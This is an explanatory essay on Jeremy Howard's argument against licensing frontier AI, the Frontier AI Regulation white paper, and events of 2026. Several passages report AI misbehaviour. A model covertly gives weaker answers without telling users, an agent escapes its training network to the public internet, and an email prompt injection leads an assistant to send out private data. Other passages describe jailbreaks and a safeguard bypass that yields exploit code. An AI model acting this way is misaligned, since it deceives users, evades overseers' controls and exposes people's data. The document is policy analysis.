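# Jeremy Howard's "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment"

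## The licensing proposal that Howard answered

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an essay by Jeremy Howard against proposals to license the development of the most capable AI models. "Dislightenment" is Howard's word for a reversal of the Enlightenment. Howard is an Australian data scientist who founded fast.ai with Rachel Thomas in 2016 to make AI accessible to people without an elite technical background. They paid for it themselves and gave away its courses and software. He was previously president and chief scientist of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, according to fast.ai's *About* page. He wrote the essay in response to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities, policy institutes and a law firm. OpenAI's page for the paper is dated 6 July 2023.

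### Weights, services and fine-tuning

The dispute concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or others can adapt to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the public used in 2023 through the chatbot ChatGPT. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the design of the network can run the model on suitable hardware, modify it and give copies to others. Copying a model costs almost nothing, while Howard thought training GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million.

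A developer can share a model by open release, posting the weights for anyone to download, or it can keep the weights on its own computers and offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot. With a restricted service, the developer can watch for misuse, refuse some requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do none of these once the weights are public.

In 2023 most people called the first option "open source". Anderljung and colleagues used the term for any model freely available online, whether or not a licence limited its use, and noted that computer scientists often define it more strictly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls a model open if its weights are widely available, and "open-weight" is the more exact name for such a model.

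Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief and on a small amount of data, that changes what an existing model does. Howard helped bring it to language models. In an undated draft, *What on earth is going on with AI?*, he describes training a network overnight on Wikipedia, using a single gaming graphics card, until it could predict the next word of a sentence. The next morning he fine-tuned it on film reviews to judge whether each reviewer had liked the film, and it beat every published system. Howard and Sebastian Ruder wrote up the method as ULMFiT, and Howard concluded that a model has abilities that stay hidden until someone trains it a little further. That lesson can support either side of the argument over open release, because hidden abilities make access to the weights more valuable to honest users but also make a model's dangers harder to know in advance.

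### The Frontier AI Regulation paper

Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They did not think that any model then in use had such capabilities, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might. They suggested, as a first rough marker, training runs above $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train one model.

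They also said a capability should count as "dangerous" only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm over what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* later called a similar idea marginal risk, measured against closed models and existing tools such as web search.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating such models before anyone has put them to a harmful use. They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. They cited modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, but granted that researchers disputed how real such jumps were. Their case does not depend entirely on the jumps, because testers cannot try every task in advance and users also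 find new abilities in models that have not changed. Asking a model to reason step by step, or giving it a calculator or a search engine, can markedly improve its answers.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is deployed. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users then find wordings that get around the refusal. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material, such as an email that looks harmless to its recipient but contains text that leads an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Some misuse looks the same as legitimate use. For example, writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing a company's internal memo, and the developer often cannot tell which the model is doing.

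The last reason is the proliferation problem. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. Capabilities spread through open release, reproduction by another developer, and theft. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of how quickly this can happen. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights; within a week users had posted them online against Meta's terms. About seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. About three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers tried to recreate it for less than $600, but later work found that the copy fell short of the original, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. Anderljung and colleagues warned that their examples were not necessarily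 typical and that some were harmless or useful.

The three problems make each other worse. A developer might publish a model in good faith, learn a year later what it can do, and have no means of calling it back. From this Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover a model's development and release as well as its later use, and they proposed three building blocks for it:

- **Safety standards**, which AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would draw up together and keep revising.
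- **Visibility for regulators**, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance**, through voluntary certification, an authority with power to punish breaches, or licences.

Under the standards they sketched, test results would determine how a developer could release a model. If severe harm was extremely unlikely, the developer could release it without further limits. If testing left real doubt, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for perhaps 12 months. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers and restrictions on fine-tuning. If a model posed the highest level of risk, the developer should not deploy it, should guard it from theft, and should consider deleting it. Identity checks and limits on fine-tuning work only while the developer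 holds the weights, so in practice the scheme would rule out open release at risk levels well below the one at which it forbade deployment.

### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

A licence requires a developer to get the government's permission in advance, whereas a fine comes after a breach. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two points at which a government could require a licence. With a deployment licence, a company could train a model freely but would have to show that it met the safety standards before offering the model widely. They compared this to the rule that a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

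A development licence would apply earlier, to the training itself. A company might have to prove that it could protect the model's weights from theft, and to assess the risks before it began a training run. Anderljung and colleagues argued for this because thieves can take a model before its release, staff and hired testers use models long before the public does, and a company may never release a model but use it privately to produce inventions. As precedents, they cited the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft, and the registration and inspection of laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. They admitted that approval at the development stage was less common than approval for sale. This version troubled Howard most, because it would decide who may build a frontier model.

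The white paper said licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that imposing licensing on the systems of 2023 could create excessive burdens. It also warned that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that regulation might centralise power. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now". They expected the rules to apply to only a handful of rich companies, since the computing alone for a frontier model would probably cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the white paper ends by saying that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", and Howard seized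 on that sentence.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that open release "can be an important public good" because it makes advanced AI cheaper and lets academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. But for frontier models, they thought it might be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible", much as security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to fix it.

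Howard thought this was incompatible with open frontier models, and the proposal's logic gives him some support. Suppose two developers train identical models on identical data, and one offers a licensed service while the other publishes the weights. The second can never give the same assurance as the first, because anyone may fine-tune its model for a new purpose, so the wait for proof of safety could be endless. An appendix to the white paper also suggests that the restrictions might extend below the frontier. Because someone could take an open model from just below the computing threshold and train it past that point, the appendix suggests minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount. That is hard to reconcile with the summary's assurance that other developers would face few burdens or none.

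### How the essay came about

Howard dates his alarm to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 while he was on a family holiday in Queensland. He had expected something like it for years but still felt "totally discombobulated", he writes in *What on earth is going on with AI?* When he returned, he called Eric Ries, an entrepreneur and author best known for the "lean startup" approach to building companies. Over the next two months he asked 54 experts what was going on and what anyone should do about it. Nearly all of them said they had no idea. Four of the experts, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Yonadav Shavit, helped write the white paper.

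The essay began as a "red team review" of that paper. The term comes mainly from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses before an enemy does. Leung, of OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, agreed to the exercise and gave Howard drafts of the paper before publication. Then the European Parliament produced its version of the AI Act, with sweeping new rules for foundation models, and Howard widened his review to cover the regulation of model development in general. Before publishing the essay, he consulted more than 70 people and looked at over 300 academic papers.

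Ries worked closely with Howard throughout, and they later founded the research lab Answer.AI with $10 million, as Clark reported in *Import AI 353*. Shavit helped Howard strengthen a critique of Shavit's own paper. This is less odd than it sounds, since the white paper carries a note that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Its acknowledgements also thank Howard for his feedback. Each side had therefore seen the other's case before either was made public, so their remaining disagreement did not come from haste or ignorance.

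Howard was not entirely polite, though. He remarked that many of the authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by investors in those companies. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had themselves brought up the issue of having co-authors from companies, called suspicion about it "healthy", and asked readers to examine the arguments closely.

The essay is dated 10 July 2023. Some readers have placed it in November because its web address contains "2023-11-07", but an Australian would more naturally read those figures as 11 July. *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, linked to it that July.

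Howard had been thinking about withholding models since 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of training GPT-2. Its predecessor had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so it would need about eighty processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or about twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but a small organisation could not. Howard thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to detect and answer the disinformation, so withholding the model would leave the most likely victims without that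 defence.

Yet he also saw merit in the delay, which would give others at least a couple of months to prepare. He did not want AI researchers to adopt a norm of "zero-day" releases, by analogy with security flaws that attackers can exploit before defenders have had any warning. Asked whether OpenAI should have released the model, his post answered, "Frankly, I don't know." When he returned to the post in 2023, he quoted its call for cooperation with outside experts but expressed little of its indecision.

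The worry about power became prominent in May 2023, after leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a "rogue human" using AI was a more likely and earlier danger than a rogue AI. They argued that a technology's greatest risks come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed were asking for rules that would secure their own position. They called for institutions that could deal with present harms and adapt to new ones, and they did not reject precaution.

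In July Howard combined this fear of concentrated power with his earlier argument that defenders should have the same tools as attackers. His thesis is that if AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, rules that give only a few companies and officials full access would create an imbalance of power more dangerous than the misuse the rules aim to prevent. He thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI and require disclosure, but leave developers free to share their models so that society at large can find and counter the threats.

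## How licensing could concentrate power

Howard's argument begins with what kind of thing a foundation model is and ends in political violence. It runs roughly like this:

1. A foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that no one will ever do harm with it.
2. A rule that demands such a guarantee therefore stops a developer from handing over the model itself. The developer can offer only a restricted service.
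3. People who hold the full model can do far more than people who use the service. They can fine-tune it as they like, study its inner workings and change its weights.
4. Anyone who wants money or power now needs the full model. Rich organisations can train their own. Others can get a copy through bribery, blackmail or theft, or work their way into power at a company that has a model or a government department that decides who may have one.
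5. Good models help their owners build better ones, so the gap grows.
6. Those who most want power capture the advantage, and history suggests that only violence undoes differences of that size. If the holders also run the surveillance needed to keep control, even violence may fail, and everyone else stays subject to them.

Howard had some evidence for the middle steps in this chain. In July 2023 no major commercial model came with its weights, and developers could fine-tune only older and weaker models. OpenAI planned to allow some fine-tuning of GPT-4, but its own staff would by then have a head start of more than a year. People were also already using AI to build AI. Google had used it to find better network designs, and developers were using the output of existing models to create training material for new ones.

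Howard's historical evidence is much weaker. He cites John F. Kennedy's line that those who make peaceful revolution impossible make violent revolution inevitable, but he doesn't work through a historical example. Some large inequalities of power have ended without a revolution. Britain, for instance, extended the vote in stages through Acts of Parliament.

The demand for a guarantee is also Howard's wording, since the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues allowed free release at its lowest level of risk. But the paper's examples support his argument. Its example of a model safe enough for free release was a chatbot that could answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones, a level GPT-4 had already passed. An assistant that could read and synthesise scientific literature as well as a person, but produced no new insights, fell one risk level higher. These were only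 possible examples, but few frontier models would qualify for open release under such a scheme.

### The two cases

Howard then considers what licensing would do in two possible futures. In the first, AI stops improving before it threatens society. Ordinary liability law could then deal with misuse, and licensing would be at worst unnecessary, perhaps with some regulatory capture of a valuable market. "That would be a shame, but we can live with it," he writes. In the second, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history and the six steps apply in full, so licensing may destroy society.

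The second case leaves out that an AI strong enough to make its owners more powerful than a state would also be dangerous in the hands of anyone who downloaded it. To reject licensing in that future, Howard has to show that open release would go better. The two cases don't establish this, so he relies on a separate claim that society at large will use open models mostly to protect itself.

There are also many possibilities between the cases. A model might help an amateur make a pathogen, or break into much of the world's software, without making its owner a rival to governments. Such a model could pose a large danger from misuse but only a moderate one from concentrated power.

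### The price of a full model

Howard thought that many organisations could afford to build their own models. He wrote that even the smallest company on the "Fortune Global 2000" had revenue of $7 billion a year, so a $100 million model would cost it about 1.4% of that. In a footnote, he allowed for rising costs, noting that the start-up Inflection AI had just raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend most of it on graphics processors. That is about 19% of $7 billion, and Howard thought hundreds of companies could still afford it.

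The $7 billion revenue figure looks wrong. Forbes, not Fortune, publishes the Global 2000 and ranks companies by profits, assets and market value as well as sales, so a company can make the list with much less revenue. Revenue also overstates what a company has available to spend, since most of it usually goes on wages, supplies and other running costs.

Training has also become far more expensive. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Databricks co-founder Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. If that cost were $2 billion, the $7 billion company in Howard's essay would have to spend 29% of a year's revenue on a single model, which might be out of date within months.

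Higher costs make concentration more likely, but they also make licensing a less important cause of it. Konwinski blames the expense, the scarcity of computing power and the incentives of a few organisations, all of which could concentrate power without a licensing board. Howard had pointed to similar forces at Google, which had more data than anyone else, kept getting more from its users, made its own chips and ran its own data centres. He thought licensing would add to these forces, because a newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the leaders' models. The board that gave permission would be an attractive target for capture, and potentially "the most powerful group in the world".

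### Whether the white paper overlooked the problem

Howard called the power difference a "huge, gaping problem" that the white paper failed to address. In fairness to the paper, he added in his first footnote that he had not seen anyone mention the problem.

Howard was wrong about that, at least for the published paper. In section 5, on uncertainties and limitations, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing could centralise power with the licensed companies. They suggested two remedies: authority to stop abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. They also warned that narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes could abuse the power to block models, and asked what checks a regulator would need and how few powers it could work with. To guard against regulatory capture, they wanted institutions that could resist private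 influence, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of the proposals took effect. The drafts Howard saw may have differed, but the paper came out four days before his essay, and the "immediate action" sentence he quoted is in the conclusion, directly after this section.

On the day the paper was published, one contributor wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that critics had "reasonably" called licensing anti-competitive. The contributor still expected some form of licensing to be necessary, but wanted to combine it with competition rules and with liability for some harms even where a developer had met every condition of its licence, because compliance might otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

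Cullen O'Keefe, one of the white paper's lead authors, later made the same point, saying that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main arguments. He added that he and another lead author had earlier written about the danger of advanced AI centralising power too much, but conceded that the paper should have said more about it. He thought Howard's anger came from a moral objection to licensing and that a longer discussion would not have changed it. Still, he thought the essay had helped people consider the trade-offs more clearly.

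O'Keefe is right that the white paper acknowledges the problem, but a few sentences on each danger are not a solution. Wide access to low-risk systems would not change who controls the most powerful models. Competition law can deal with a firm that abuses its market position, but Howard was also worried about what a firm might do with a full model in private. The white paper's best answer to that is to require a licence for development, the form of licensing Howard liked least.

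### Can models leak to everyone and still belong to a few?

Howard says that licensing would leave a few groups with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, but it is hard to call it a monopoly if as many people get the model as he expects. He says that nobody can control the spread of models, because anyone can copy a file of numbers. His list of the "haves" starts with big companies, organised crime and governments, and goes on to everyone who gets the weights from a friend, downloads them from hackers on the darknet, or copies them after that.

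Howard can hold both views if he gives up part of each. Criminals and hostile governments would use stolen weights, but hospitals and ordinary businesses would not build their services on them, and most citizens would not go looking for them. Leaks would therefore help people willing to break the law and leave the law-abiding majority worse off than under open release. Also, if a lab uses its newest model to build the next one, whoever steals a copy may always be a generation behind, so old models could spread widely while the best stayed with a few companies.

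Howard warns that criminals would obtain leaked models and that licensing would concentrate power in the companies that hold them. He treats both dangers as if they would occur together at full strength, but the more often models leaked, the less power the companies would gain from controlling them. He also argues that governments could not enforce limits on training. To the extent that he is right, licensing would have less power to create a monopoly.

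### How access narrowed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access to a restricted group of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

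Mythos falls between Howard's two cases. It was dangerous in a particular field, but its owner, Anthropic, was not close to overpowering a government. Anthropic held the model back, though no law required this.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Howard had predicted a similar division between a full model and a restricted service.

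Fable 5 limited help with frontier AI development as well as with hacking and weapons. If someone asked for help building the systems used to train large models, for example, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason, quoted by Willison (2026), was "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". A leading lab now openly agreed with Howard that good models help their owners build better ones.

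Researchers were furious about Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported objections from open-model researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. The adviser, Dean Ball, wrote that the policy lent weight to the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, but it kept them in place.

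### Howard's rule for the leading lab

Howard proposed the reverse policy in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that a lab that has the top-ranked model and wants to slow AI's improvement of itself should agree not to use that model for frontier research, and should let everyone else have it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, adding that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He said Anthropic had instead kept its best model for its own research and hindered other people's.

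The frontier could still advance under the rule. If the second-ranked lab used the leader's model to build a better one, it would become the new leader and have to stop using its own best model while the old leader caught up. Labs could keep overtaking each other indefinitely. The rule would do more to keep the leading labs close together, which matters more to Howard. He added that he did not want to slow such research at all and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". His point was that a lab that says the field should slow down should, to be consistent, start with itself.

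Anthropic later moved some way in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A waiting period restrains the company's own researchers, as Howard wanted, but does not by itself give anyone else the model.

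### A licence without a licensing law

On Friday 12 June, two days after Howard's thread became public, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

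The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the bypass added little to what people could already do and would hardly have counted as a dangerous capability under the white paper's own definition.

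The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department relied on existing export law, but it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had held for years that using cloud software remotely was not an export. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The same day another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

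The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access returned the next day.

Officials did not publish the original order or explain it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Whether or not that is true, the secrecy made it hard to rule out. Anderljung and colleagues had worried that this kind of power could be abused under a licensing law, but the government used it in this case without a licensing law.

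Anthropic complied with the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. A sceptic could see this as a leading company asking for rules that suit it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that accusation two days earlier, when Amodei called for mandatory testing.

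These events give considerable support to Howard's fear of concentration. Within three months, a company and a government department had decided between them who could use some of the world's strongest models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) drew a similar lesson, although it allowed that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. But training costs, commercial interest, real security worries and old export powers were enough to concentrate control without Congress passing a law that required a licence to build or release AI.

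These events count against Howard's more extreme prediction, that the owners of such models could become more powerful than any state. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown that evening. The public also regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks.

A licensing law could still concentrate power further by adding a barrier for newcomers, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests that. It could also have improved on what Commerce did, with published criteria and a right of appeal, and it might have covered Anthropic's internal use of its models. The order, as reported, was aimed at foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably go on using the models while its customers could not. Howard had warned about this kind of gap between insiders and everyone else, and a development licence is one of the few proposals that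 would let a regulator put conditions on the insiders.

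## Regulating the use of AI rather than its training

Howard's alternative to licensing depends on distinguishing between developing a model and using it. Development means training, in which a computer adjusts the model's weights until its outputs are close to the ones the developer wants. Use means making the model part of a system that does something, such as a medical device or a program that sends email. Howard points out that a model by itself is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. He argues that it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, and that developing a model therefore "cannot be a harmful activity".

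A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished instead between release, which means giving someone else the weights and code, and deployment, which means running a system that uses them. He wanted safety law to cover all deployment, including systems that a company runs only for its own staff, but not release. To illustrate that weights do nothing on their own, he printed the first ten from Meta's Llama 3, which are numbers such as 0.0005 and 0.0012.

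All this is true, but it doesn't settle when a government should step in. A pathogen in a sealed vial harms nobody either, but governments still control who may keep one, because a rule about opening the vial would come too late. The case for regulating a model's development likewise depends on whether a rule on its use could still prevent the harm. For most misuse it could, or a court could at least order compensation for the victims. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate the development only of models that could cause harm too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

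### What Howard would regulate

Howard would start by holding people liable for crimes they commit using AI. The maker of the tool would be liable only if it was negligent or contributed directly. He took the general approach from Alex Engler, a policy analyst who wanted governments to regulate risky applications and leave open-source models alone. Howard's submission on a Californian bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), named healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as areas that needed such rules.

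Howard would also require disclosure. Developers could have to explain how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone planning to connect an automated AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and an audit first. He therefore accepts advance checks in principle, provided they apply to a particular use.

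Howard's last proposal is to harden infrastructure. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, for example, governments should secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but argues it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. He also expects AI to help find the weak points, since an AI must be able to identify a weakness to exploit it.

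Anderljung and colleagues supported hardening, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for worrying sequences. But they doubted that rules for particular sectors would be enough, because such rules bind hospitals and power companies much better than they bind terrorists or hostile governments.

Howard is right about finding weaknesses, but fixing them often takes longer. Each of the thousands of software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found needed a repair, which users then had to install. Some misuse also exploits a person's trust and leaves no infrastructure to harden, as when a fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice.

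### Theft and internal use

The white paper's case for regulating development rested partly on the risk that models could be stolen before release and partly on what companies do with models in private. Howard's later definition addresses much of the concern about private use. Under it, a company that uses an unreleased model to write its software or invent its products has deployed that model, so the rules he favours would apply.

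Theft is a harder case for Howard's proposal to regulate use. A thief will not disclose what he connects the model to, and liability means little to a foreign intelligence service. A regulator can reach only the developer, which has to act before the theft. Training a frontier model can take months, and developers commonly save copies during that time to check progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing these copies for dangerous capabilities, partly so that developers would know what they were guarding. A law that applied only from deployment would not protect these copies.

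A security rule could make the theft of model weights slower and rarer even if, as Howard could answer, no rule will stop a determined state. It need not restrict open release either, since a government could require strong security for unpublished weights and still allow their owner to publish them.

### The September 2026 training pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet during a training run. It was supposed to practise search tasks on a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and got through to a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

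OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The pause was its second in three months, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

The agent got out while OpenAI was still training it, a situation close to one Howard had described two years earlier. He wrote that a developer might connect a model's inputs and outputs to outside systems during training. He counted that as deployment, agreed that it could cause harm, and argued that a rule covering internal deployment would make a separate rule for training unnecessary. On this view, the OpenAI model was already in use, so the incident does not refute Howard, although it appears to at first.

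The reply preserves his principle but removes much of the practical difference between his position and the white paper's. When Howard wrote the essay, most of the computing in training went into predicting the next word of stored text, which affects nothing outside the computer. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to how well the model did. If every such attempt counts as a deployment, a law on deployment would also regulate much of training.

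OpenAI also thought it had not connected the agent to the live internet. A rule that applied only to connected models would have taken effect only when the safeguards failed. To prevent the failure, a regulator would have had to ask about containment before the run began. Such a requirement would regulate development, even if the statute called it a rule on use.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In October the company said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment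 and external deployment, including a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In 2024 Howard had objected to a legal requirement for shutdown controls before training, arguing that the numbers in a model "aren't doing anything".

One agent visiting a chatbot is a small breach, and OpenAI stopped the run without a regulator ordering it to. The incident is therefore decent evidence that training needs safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it should require a licence.

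### Could anyone enforce limits on training?

Howard thought that limits on development would fail even if they were desirable. He expected weights to leak, and he believed that people could train large models without a data centre. AI is trained on the same kind of graphics processors that run computer games, and he wrote in 2023 that more of this computing power was in gaming than in AI. Gamers could install a small program and donate their spare capacity. Volunteers had already done this for Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

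To stop them, a government would have to watch personal computers. Yonadav Shavit, one of the white paper's contributors, had studied how chips could record what they were training, and had called surveillance of citizens' own machines "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard agreed but thought nothing less would work, since people would buy chips from any manufacturer that left the surveillance out. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, had proposed airstrikes on unauthorised data centres. Howard concluded that bombing data centres and monitoring every computer was "the only way" to get the compliance the white paper called for. A footnote limits this conclusion to the case where AI is powerful enough to justify such regulation.

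Cullen O'Keefe later quoted that sentence as an example of how Howard had portrayed the white paper, and inserted three exclamation marks. His irritation is understandable, because the paper proposes audits, fines and licences for a few very large developers, and does not propose bombing anyone or inspecting home computers. Howard was describing what he thought the proposal would need in order to work, but he required complete compliance, which few laws achieve. A rule that kept a dangerous capability out of general circulation for two years would allow time for the hardening that Howard himself recommends.

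His argument is stronger if a single secret training run could cause a catastrophe, and in that case it matters a great deal how much computing volunteers can pool. The raw quantity is less of an obstacle than one might expect. If a good gaming card sustains $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, it would take about 63,000 years to perform the $10^{26}$ operations that the white paper suggested as a first marker for frontier AI. With perfect cooperation, 230,000 such cards would take about 100 days.

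Home computers would not work together perfectly to train a model. In Folding@home, each computer can work on its own piece of the problem for a long time. Machines training one model have to keep combining their changes to the same weights, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. A large model also won't fit in the memory of one gaming card.

Training runs completed over the internet are much smaller than frontier runs. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on several continents, which comes to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens,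 or roughly $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about 1/200 of the white paper's marker. Covenant's participants also used data-centre processors, whereas Howard had imagined gamers taking part.

For now, a regulator could find most frontier training by looking at a few companies with enormous data centres, but that could change. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their scheme partly assumed that training is expensive. If millions of people could afford to create frontier models, they wrote, it might make more sense to regulate use and protect against dangerous uses. That approach is close to Howard's own policy.

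They also noted that better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing, and suggested that a legal threshold could be lowered over time to keep up. That would bring more developers, including smaller ones, under the law every year. Howard's warning about surveillance is exaggerated if the law covers five companies, but it becomes less exaggerated as that number grows to five thousand.

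### California's two bills

In 2024, Howard applied his distinction to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, including some duties before training began. In his April submission, he repeated that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot rule out misuse. He added that if the law made those makers liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

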